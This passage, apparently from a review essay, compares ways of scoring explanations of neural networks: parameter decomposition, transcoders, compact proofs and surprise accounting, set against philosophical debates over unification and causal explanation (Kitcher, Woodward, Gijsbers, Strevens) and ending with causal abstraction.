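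| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, the rest partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

According to the last row, the roughly 205 subcomponents per token match a model that had done only about an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 recovered 10%, although comparing this figure across models is risky.

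The decomposition holds up only against a weak adversary. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, where 0 means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would diverge by at most about 10.8, so the strongest masks made the model confidently wrong, even though they altered only subcomponents that the method had classed as unimportant.

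Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect robustness is the right goal either. A network in superposition contains many mechanisms that are idle on a given input but still add a little interference. As in the example of the 100 subcomponents, an unrestricted search can make idle mechanisms look important by keeping only the interference that pushes one way. To prevent this, their evaluation makes the search use one set of masks for 128 texts. They are unsure how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which ablations people will want to perform.

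### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder, which is closely related to the SAE, predicts a layer's output from its input using a few entries from a large dictionary. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, but its structure differs from the network's. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons at once, either with transcoders or with the subcomponents of the original matrices. For a given number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the model's loss less than the transcoders did, and this held for all three ways of counting parts.

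That comparison favored parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer separately. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, parameter decomposition lost its lead. Some transcoders raised the loss by only 0.23, against 0.42 for the subcomponents. But these transcoders had trained on clean inputs from the original model. When they instead received inputs containing the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3, while the subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. The remaining advantage of parameter decomposition is therefore that it is more reliable when conditions change. The transcoders had probably learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors.

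The evidence on feature splitting is better. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders used nearly every entry they were given. This count differs slightly from the one that gave 10,000. The ablation rule explains the result. If training replaced one general subcomponent with many narrow copies and marked only one copy as important on each input, the masks would switch on the other copies as well, and the combined output would be too large and point the wrong way.

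In the small decompositions, 57% of transcoder entries resembled several parts in a larger decomposition, but only 2.7% of subcomponents did. The 2.7% figure is weak evidence that subcomponents don't split, because subcomponents from decompositions of different sizes generally resembled each other little, and a part with no close match counts as not having split.

Analyzing subcomponents can reveal mechanisms that are hidden when we analyze attention heads. One head in the model mostly attends to the preceding token, as the earlier head $H_1$ does in the induction template. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix produce this behavior in several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer had little effect. A template that assigns this behavior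 to a single head may therefore describe the mechanism in terms of the wrong unit.

They also rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They had picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. So the experiment shows that people can edit a model through its subcomponents, at least in an easy case.

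### The princess's crown

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, while an adversary altered the others, and ended up with 150.

Two paths through these subcomponents contribute most. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through the last layer's attention. Ablating a single subcomponent on this path makes "his" the model's top prediction. The other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns.

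Repeating the search without an adversary gave only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main parts of the same two paths. Run alone, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and they also work for "The lady lost", so by the usual tests they are an excellent explanation. But when a brief search altered the subcomponents outside the six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With the set of 150, the same kind of search lowered it only to 0.443. The six can produce the right word, but they do not account for the parts of the model that keep it from predicting other words instead.

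The choice between 6 and 150 depends on which facts an explanation has to cover, as with the spacing rule. The shorter account is better if it has to cover only the output, but it is false if it also has to cover what happens when other parts change. Still, 150 may be too many. The search worked on one sentence, where it can exploit interference, and Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent this by sharing masks across texts. They think all 150 probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have dropped them.

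The same procedure gave 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown". They included 95 of the 150 found for the princess sentence, at the same positions. The path from the verb was among those shared, but the subcomponent that carries femaleness was absent. This overlap is a modest unification, since the same parts help explain two predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for building on such overlaps, which groups subcomponents into larger components. It minimizes

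$$\sum_i s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is needed, and $r_i$ is its total rank. They want the cost of naming groups to be low because they expect that reusing the same components on different inputs makes it easier to unify separate explanations. This is close to Kitcher's reason for preferring few patterns. The grouping looks only at subcomponents that are needed at the same token, however, so it could miss the link between the query and key parts of an induction head, which may act at different tokens. They rarely used the groups in their analyses, since the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

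### Which description should be short

Describing the parameters of the network that sorts sentences by language would solve the spacing problem. If no combination of ablations to the weights that track spacing changed a label, those weights would have a causal importance of zero and need no bits to describe, however much the spacing varied.

But researchers want to understand the computation, and a short list of weights may not give a short account of it. Bushnaq and colleagues call minimizing the description length of the parameters "merely a proxy measure". They have no reason to think their penalties on rank and frequency are the best choice, and they say the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

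Subcomponents with the same rank can differ in how hard they are to understand. A subcomponent that drives one neuron and a subcomponent that drives all 3,072 both have rank one, but the second could be far harder to follow, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input. Rank also depends on the layout of the network. Braun and colleagues note that the same computation may get a higher rank if training has spread it over two layers instead of one.

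The circuits for "her" and "his" have a related gap, because their connections only record how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one sentence. That isn't enough to calculate the model's output without running the model. A full explanation would also have to state how the influences combine at each neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary study of these combinations and found them simpler than they might have been, but they call this far from definitive. Two networks could need equally many subcomponents of equal rank on every input, yet one could take much longer to explain because its influences combine in more complicated ways. Researchers can't yet measure the length of that part of the explanation.

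## Scoring explanations by proof length and by remaining surprise

The number and rank of subcomponents measure how much of a network an explanation mentions, but not how much work it takes to get from those parts to the network's output. Compact proofs and surprise accounting measure that work more directly and apply to any explanation, whether it refers to heads, features or weights.

### Proving that a network finds the maximum

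*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches some accuracy. The paper tests this on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

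A proof of this kind has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The other is a record of that calculation for one particular model. The theorem is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure the proof's tightness by dividing the proven lower bound on accuracy by the true accuracy.

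Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no arithmetic. At the other extreme, running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes 2⁴⁷ operations. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the model works.

Shorter proofs use the mechanism that Gross and colleagues found, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 39, then 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39, and 12 and 7 get almost none. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

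The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a model that is right on certain simple inputs is also right on mixtures of them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such triples, and checking each in its worst order proves that the model is at least 95.3% accurate.

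To shorten the proof further, they had to avoid checking every triple. They grouped together all the numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for what the head copies from them. This does limited harm because the head gives those numbers little attention.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
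| Check every triple | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column is their measure of how much the proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that someone would still have to observe to describe the model completely, given the structure that the proof assumes. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs.

Most of the reduction in proof length comes from the architecture. The argument about averages, which holds for any one-layer transformer without neurons, helps to shorten the proof by a factor of four million. Using the learned rule as well shortens it by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

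Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds at a fixed length. Some strategies replace the matrix that governs attention with a simpler one that tracks only the size of the numbers. The closer a model's real matrix was to the simpler one, the tighter the bound. Even in the clearest case, though, this accounted for only 41% of the variation between models.

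The strategies also worked on 604 further models, some of which had to find the largest of 20 numbers. For those models, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but checking triples guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Errors that might not cancel

The matrix that governs attention is a product of four matrices. Its main direction, which tracks the size of the numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping everything else changes little. Gross and colleagues tried to save more operations by simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification caused a small error, but the researchers had no short argument that the errors don't reinforce one another, so they had to assume the worst combination. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

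Errors with unrelated signs mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it rules that case out. Adversarial masks similarly find harmful combinations that random masks miss. The gap between the typical error and the worst one grows with the number of parts, so it is a serious obstacle to proofs about large networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up.

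The same obstacle appears in networks with neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 neurons that add two numbers $a$ and $b$, wrapping around at 59. These networks represent numbers as positions on a circle, and the neurons have to turn the angle $k(a+b)/2$ into $k(a+b)$, where $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. Earlier researchers had run every input to check that the neurons do this, but had not explained how.

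Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle $\phi$, that its output weights use almost exactly $2\phi$, and that these angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, so one formula replaces hundreds of separate descriptions.

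The sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove upper bounds on this error of 48% to 70%. These bounds are loose, but only a bound of 100% or more would be uninformative. They couldn't efficiently prove that places with too many rectangles make up for neighboring places with too few. They then trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies.

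The analysis also corrected the earlier account. These networks average the positions of $a$ and $b$ on a circle, and two opposite points average to nearly zero, which should make the answer unreliable. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which compensates for this. Other researchers have applied compact proofs to networks that learn group multiplication, a generalization of this task.

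### Explanations that allow for chance

The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

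To prove the conclusion of the induction template, researchers would have to show that nothing else in the network cancels the induction head's effect. A heuristic explanation can assume this, and researchers revise the conclusion if they find a part that cancels it. The center wrote a heuristic explanation of the same maximum-finding model, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but unlike a bound, an estimate can be too high.

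To score such explanations, the center adds two quantities in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation is the number of things that had to turn out a certain way for it to work. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior still is to someone who accepts the explanation.

The center's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

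| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely, so each output carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR cuts the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input. Specifying this takes one bit because the gate could have been an AND. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each of 15 pairs of wires. The pattern makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, but this raises the chance of TRUE only to about 78%, so the reduction in surprise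 barely offsets the added bits. Matching the seven pairs of gates takes seven more bits and shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and their OR is too.

Counting the final OR as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If nine in ten gates in such circuits were ORs, it would count as only 0.15 bits. Description lengths depend on the choice of code in much the same way.

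### Surprise in trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's first published examples from trained networks are tiny. *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, includes a network with 10 parameters that takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network's decision depends on a weighted difference of the two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits. In four regions they only had to check which number had the larger coefficient, which took 4 bits. In the other two, the coefficients had to agree to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 22 bits. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left.

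The center calls this a full understanding, because selecting the network plausibly took at least 40 bits of optimization. By this standard, a lookup table adequately explains a network that has memorized facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

The standard is hard to meet. The center believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for example, stores the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest number. They also built a larger network by hand on the same idea, and it reached 99% accuracy. But they could not use what they learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so by their own standard the explanation is incomplete.

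Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a more practical test. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of parameters, with which one can estimate the network's average output at least as well as by running random inputs with the same amount of computation. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the output's probability, one in 10¹⁸, from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸. An early version of the conjecture allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer, so the revised version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may be too complicated for any person to read.

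*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs. It calculates the means, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. It is reasonable to assume that these weights have no special structure because they are random. Training adds structure, which an explanation of a trained network has to describe.

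### Assumptions and reuse

Like the minimum description length principle, surprise accounting settles Kitcher's trade-off by adding up bits. A permissive pattern either leaves more choices to fill in, which raises its own surprise, or predicts the facts less precisely, which raises the remaining surprise. However, the two methods describe different things. "Always TRUE" is a very short description of the logic circuit's outputs, but it doesn't explain why this arrangement of 15 gates produces them. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the bits measure how lucky its arrangement looks.

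Extra assumptions also count against an explanation in compact proofs. Researchers have to check every claim about the network against its weights, which adds operations to the proof, and a claim that is only approximately true loosens the bound. But operations and accuracy have no common unit, so the method cannot rank a short, loose proof against a long, tight one.

One proof about the maximum covers 17 million inputs, but they all belong to one behavior, and *Evaluating Explanations* rates compact proofs poorly on unification. Researchers could give credit for reuse under both methods by scoring several behaviors together. Suppose it takes 50 bits to explain an induction mechanism and another 10 bits to apply it to each of three behaviors. Three separate explanations would take 180 bits, and a joint one would take 80. Each of the center's worked examples concerns a single behavior, so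 none of them tests joint scoring.

### Which parts the network uses

Suppose researchers try to prove that the network sorts sentences by language accurately, using only the rule about the space before the final mark. The direction that tracks this spacing doesn't affect the labels, so they would have to assume the worst about every other part of the network, and the proof would guarantee nothing. Compact proofs therefore exclude explanations that cite only parts that have no effect on the output.

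A short proof or a tight bound does not guarantee that an explanation identifies the parts that matter. The brute-force proof has the tightest bound but identifies no parts. If a network has two heads that both copy the largest number, and the first head's effect is strong enough, researchers can prove the network accurate while assuming the worst about the second, and never learn that it does the same job. A proof does establish that its guaranteed accuracy would hold even if the parts it treats as unknown took their worst values within the range it considers. Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs tend to be less true to the model's internals, because shortening them means replacing real matrices with simpler ones.

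Surprise accounting also excludes the spacing rule, as long as researchers derive their estimate from the network's weights, but its default assumptions leave more room for error. In the center's example, a curve-detecting neuron in a vision model feeds a later curve detector, and researchers normally assume that no other neuron cancels this signal. If one did, and a third neuron drove the later detector instead, an explanation that cites the first neuron could still predict when the later detector responds. Little surprise would remain, even though the explanation would be wrong about the cause.

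The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to detect cases where a network does well through the wrong mechanism. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, one of the center's researchers admits that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also concedes that "mechanistic", the center's word for estimates that follow from a network's structure, still lacks a clear definition. Researchers would still have to ablate neurons to find out which one drives the curve detector.

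## The view that causes explain and unification only helps

On the causal view, explaining an event means saying what brought it about. Unification can help people find causes or decide which ones are worth mentioning, but it cannot turn something that is not a cause into an explanation. For example, an account that names the wrong neuron as the driver of a curve detector could predict every response and fit well with what researchers say about the rest of the network, but on this view it would not explain the responses.

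### What makes something a cause

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people never observe a connection between cause and effect, only one kind of event regularly following another. Salmon answered by describing physical connections. Two processes interact causally if they meet and both are changed afterward, as when billiard balls collide and roll off in new directions. A process is causal if it can carry such a change onward. White light that passes through red glass stays red, so a beam of light is a causal process. A shadow moving along a wall is not, because if a lamp brightens the shadow at one spot, the change disappears when the shadow moves past that spot.

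Kitcher doubted that a continuous process must link a cause to its effect. Suppose a time traveler eats a sandwich, vanishes, and reappears years later with the sandwich in his stomach. It is there because he ate it, although no such process links the two moments. Eating it counts as the cause because the sandwich would not be there if he hadn't eaten it.

James Woodward built an account of causation on claims of this kind in 2003. Roughly, X causes Y if Y would change under some change to X that does not affect Y by any other route. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers interventionist accounts like this one alongside accounts of mechanisms and Michael Strevens's account, discussed below.

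Woodward's account suits neural networks well because ablation is an intervention in his sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network as precisely as they like and repeat the experiment exactly. Unificationists, however, have to compare whole systems of belief, and Shaffer (2020) objects in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* that this takes far more computation than any scientific community can manage.

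### The flagpole and the hexed salt

The best evidence for the causal view is that some deductions don't explain their conclusions. Given the sun's angle, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the height, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Philosophers call this the asymmetry problem.

The irrelevance problem is that a deduction can rely on premises that have nothing to do with the result. A magician casts a spell over some table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample will, but the spell is not the reason it dissolves.

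Woodward's test gives the right answer in both cases. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground would not make the pole taller. Salt would dissolve just as well without a spell on it. The spacing rule for the network that sorts sentences by language fails the test, as the spell does, because ablating the direction that tracks spacing changes no labels.

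### Kitcher's answer

Kitcher agreed with all these verdicts but thought unification could lead to them without any prior knowledge of causes. Chemists derive the fact that salt dissolves from the molecular structure of salt and water, and the same pattern covers hexed salt, unhexed salt and many other substances. Someone who relies only on the spell cannot derive that unhexed salt dissolves. Someone who uses both patterns needs one more pattern than the chemists to derive the same conclusions.

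An opponent could say that the salt dissolved because it was hexable, meaning that a magician could have cast a spell on it. All salt is hexable, so this pattern covers as many cases as the chemists' pattern. Kitcher answered that the derivation works without the word "hexable", so a principle of simplification requires dropping it.

In the flagpole case, Kitcher appealed to a general pattern that derives an object's present size from its origin and later history. This pattern covers windows, organisms, stars and mountain ranges as well as poles. A pattern that derives size from shadows does not cover objects in the dark. Adding the shadow pattern to the general one increases the number of patterns without adding conclusions, and using the shadow pattern alone leaves the sizes of some objects underived.

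Here too the opponent can try to widen the pattern to cover objects that cast no shadow. An unlit tower would cast one if someone lit it, a pane of glass if someone painted it, and a star if someone blocked its own light. For the gut of an embryo, we would have to imagine unrolling it under a lamp. Perhaps every object has some disposition like these from which its size follows, but a predicate that covers them all is a long list joined by "or". Kitcher required patterns to use only projectible predicates, the kind that scientists accept as a basis for generalizing from observed cases. This rules out the list, and without it the shadow pattern breaks up into many patterns.

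Kitcher concluded that the "because" of causation comes from the "because" of explanation. In his account, people learn to talk about causes from earlier generations, who worked out what depends on what by trying to unify their beliefs. This reverses the causal view, in which people find causes first and then use them to explain.

One of Kitcher's arguments for the reversal concerns experiments. Two balls collide on a transparent table lit from above, and their shadows meet on the floor. The balls and their shadows all change direction. Salmon wanted to show by experiment that the balls interact and the shadows don't. If someone lights part of the floor so that one shadow disappears, the other still turns. Kitcher asked why nobody tests the balls the same way, by removing one and pushing the other at the moment they would have collided. The remaining ball would still turn, but nobody would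 conclude that the balls don't interact. Scientists know which experiment is fair because they already know a good deal about causes, so causal knowledge cannot start with experiments.

This argument is weaker for networks because researchers start with some causal knowledge. They know the weights and the order of the computation, so they can tell without comparing patterns of argument that, for a fixed input, changing a later layer cannot change an earlier one. They still have to choose what replaces an ablated activation, such as zero or an average value, and the choice can affect the result.

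### Gijsbers's objections

*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) slightly revises objections first published in 2007. In one, scientists may know the length of a pole's shadow and the position of the sun, but nothing about who built the pole. The shadow pattern then yields a conclusion that the general pattern does not. Gijsbers thinks Kitcher can avoid this objection only by assuming that all the relevant information is available.

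Given all the information, however, another pattern does just as well. The known fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one can derive an object's size at any earlier time from its final state and the changes it went through. This pattern can't explain final states, but it explains initial ones instead. It covers as much as Kitcher's general pattern and derives causes from their effects, so unification gives no reason to prefer explanations that run from cause to effect.

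A defender of Kitcher could appeal again to what scientists actually know, which often isn't enough to reason backward from effects to causes. For example, nobody can work out the shape of an ice cube from the puddle it leaves. But if only what scientists actually know counts, the pole of unknown origin is a problem again. Inferring its height from its shadow adds a conclusion but also adds a pattern, and Kitcher has no rule for weighing one against the other. Most networks are like the puddle, because researchers usually can't recover a number that ReLU has set to zero. Reasoning forward through a network therefore tends to yield more conclusions, so unification may well favor the right direction there. However, it would do so because of a fact about arithmetic and would tell researchers nothing new.

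Gijsbers also objects that accidental regularities can unify facts without explaining them. Suppose all that survives of a destroyed town is a list of its inhabitants, their clubs, and whether each was bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was large enough, a pattern that derives baldness from membership unifies the list, since it yields many facts from one generalization. But membership does not explain why John, one of the members, was bald. Kitcher cannot just ban accidental generalizations, because they sometimes do explain. If someone asks why no Rotary member belonged to the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club, "they were all bald" is a good answer.

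The same example counts against Schurz and Lambert, whose score also rises when one generalization covers many facts. Their bonus for causal arguments deals with asymmetry, but it relies on a concept of cause from outside the theory of unification. Gijsbers argues that Kitcher's stringency requirement does not rule out empty patterns, such as one that derives each fact from itself.

These arguments are meant to show that unifying is not enough for explaining. Gijsbers argues that it isn't necessary either, and his example is Planck's postulate that light comes in quanta. The postulate explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, but it conflicted with the wave theory of light and so undid many connections that physicists had established. Almost nobody believed it at first, and neither did Planck, but Gijsbers holds that if Planck had believed it, he would have been right to consider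 it a good explanation.

### The unificationists' replies

Schurz uses a similar episode to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the spectrum of hydrogen by postulating that electrons have certain stable orbits, which made no sense in classical mechanics. Most scientists at the time found this explanation unsatisfying, and Schurz thinks they were right, because the postulates needed explaining as much as the spectrum did. The two philosophers mostly agree about the history but disagree about whether the scientists were dissatisfied with the explanation itself or only with the evidence for its premises, and neither episode settles the question.

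Schurz nevertheless gives up the claim that every explanation has to unify. He compares the concept of explanation to the concept of a bird. Typical birds have wings and fly, and flying is still relevant to being a bird even though some birds don't fly. Typical explanations likewise make a fact expectable, cite its causes and unify it with other facts, but an explanation can lack one of these properties.

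In one of his examples, which came from critics, truck drivers speed more often than car drivers because more of them have radar detectors. This explanation cites a cause, and someone who wanted to reduce speeding could use it. But why more truck drivers have detectors is just as puzzling. It is more satisfying to learn that their income depends on how many miles they drive.

The comparison with birds answers Gijsbers's counterexamples, but it doesn't help an interpretability researcher choose between a unifying account and a causal one. It shows only that each has a property typical of explanations.

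Schurz (2015), in *Causality and unification*, tries to remove the conflict by arguing that causal explanations are better because they unify statistical regularities better. Ice cream sales and shark attacks, for example, rise and fall together, but the correlation should largely disappear if we compare only days with the same weather. Statisticians call this screening off. Two independent causes can also become correlated when we look only at cases where their common effect occurred. If either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm rang, then learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Schurz argues that the basic principles of causal networks give the best unifying explanation of both phenomena, and perhaps the only one. This is a good reason to believe in causes, but the more unifying explanation in a particular case may still not cite the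 right cause, as the Rotary example shows.

Bangu (2017) examines the assumptions behind the link between unification and explanation, including that explanations provide understanding. A causal theorist can accept that assumption, and even that unified theories provide understanding. The two sides disagree only if unificationists add that nothing else provides understanding.

### Two compromises

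Salmon came to think that both sides were describing a real kind of explanation. He tells of an airplane passenger who correctly bet that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated for takeoff. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, so the air pressure is higher at the back, and the light balloon moves toward the lower pressure in front. The other appeals to Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so this one moves in the direction of the acceleration. Salmon regards the first explanation as causal, because it shows how a thing works, and the second as unifying, because it fits the thing into a general picture of the world. He thinks that neither is better in itself. He also thinks that only unifying explanations are available for certain quantum correlations between distant particles.

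Gijsbers makes a similar division in a talk abstract published by Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, but uses the word "explanation" for only one side of it. Explanations give one kind of understanding, and successful classifications, which have to unify what people know, give another. A catalogue that groups a network's circuits by type could give the second kind of understanding without explaining any of the circuits.

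Strevens's 2004 paper gives unification a more definite role. According to AcaWiki's *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified*, his account combines the two views but stays closer to the causal one. It starts from a true causal story and removes whatever made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a ten-kilogram cannonball breaks a window. The explanation omits the ball's color and replaces its exact mass with "heavy enough", because a nine-kilogram ball would also have broken the window. The resulting explanation is simpler and more general, so it covers many other broken windows. Strevens also requires the explanation to be cohesive, which prevents people from making it more general by joining unrelated causes with "or".

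On this view, unification helps us choose among causal explanations but cannot justify one that gets the causes wrong. The view also explains why a complete record of a network's arithmetic is a poor explanation, even though every step in it is a cause. Most of those steps could have been somewhat different without changing the behavior. Removing the details of particular tokens and weights leaves the induction template, provided that the heads it covers work in the same way.

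### Causes first, then virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the causal demand first in *Evaluating Explanations*. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network, and not about the software around it.
- It refers to things that exist in the network.
- It gives a step-by-step causal chain that ends in the behavior.
- It makes predictions that tests could refute.

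Only valid explanations are then compared on their virtues, which include accuracy, simplicity, unification and appeal to general laws. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is valid but does badly in the comparison, because it is very complex and treats every input separately.

The framework gives most weight to whether an explanation is simple, predicts facts that were unknown when it was proposed, and is hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. The paper's example of an explanation that is easy to vary is the myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, since other gods would do as well. In the explanation by the tilt of the Earth's axis, every part plays a role. The paper does not include unification among these three virtues, but recommends it as a direction for research.

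The paper then grades four methods in a table on how well each takes a property into account. The simplest is clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member.

| Method | Causal-mechanistic | Unification | General laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderately | Poorly | Poorly |
| Circuits | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
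| Compact proofs | Well | Poorly | Moderately |

Clustering shortens the description of a network's inputs but doesn't show how the network computes anything. Sparse autoencoders explain only part of a network, and some of their features may have little effect on its output. Researchers who look for circuits check causes, but they usually study one task at a time, and they don't count it in a circuit's favor when it shares parts with a circuit for another task. The compact proofs method directly favors explanations that are accurate and simple.

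These grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgments on a three-level rubric, so they carry less weight than measurements would. Some are open to dispute. For example, they give SAEs some credit for co-explanation, because one dictionary serves for all the activations in a layer, but grade them poorly on unification, which they define as the expected value of co-explanation. The grades also concern what a method rewards, not what it can find. Circuit research, for example, found the induction head, which the paper cites as a component that models reuse for many tasks. The low unification grades still plausibly describe practice, since none of the four methods normally scores an explanation by how many different behaviors it covers.

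### Matching interventions

With causal abstraction, researchers can require an explanation to be simple and to identify the right causes. They propose a small causal model with a few understandable variables, then divide the network's variables into groups and match each group to one variable in the small model. The small model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a group has the same effect as intervening on the matching variable.

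For the network that sorts sentences, a small model might have one variable for the space before the final punctuation mark and another for the label. To test this model, researchers could run the network on a French sentence while replacing the part of the activations that tracks spacing with its value from an English sentence. The small model predicts that the label will change to "English". But the network still outputs "French", so the small model fails. A small model based on letters passes only if swapping the activations that track letter patterns changes the label.

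Matching interventions is not enough, because any network is a perfect abstraction of itself. The small model must also be simpler than the network to be useful. For circuits, researchers often add two requirements. A circuit is complete if it and the whole network still perform alike after researchers remove any set of the circuit's parts from both. It is minimal if every part affects its performance, at least once some of the other parts are gone. A circuit cannot always meet both requirements and also match the network's outputs, so researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit.

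### A case that would separate the two sides

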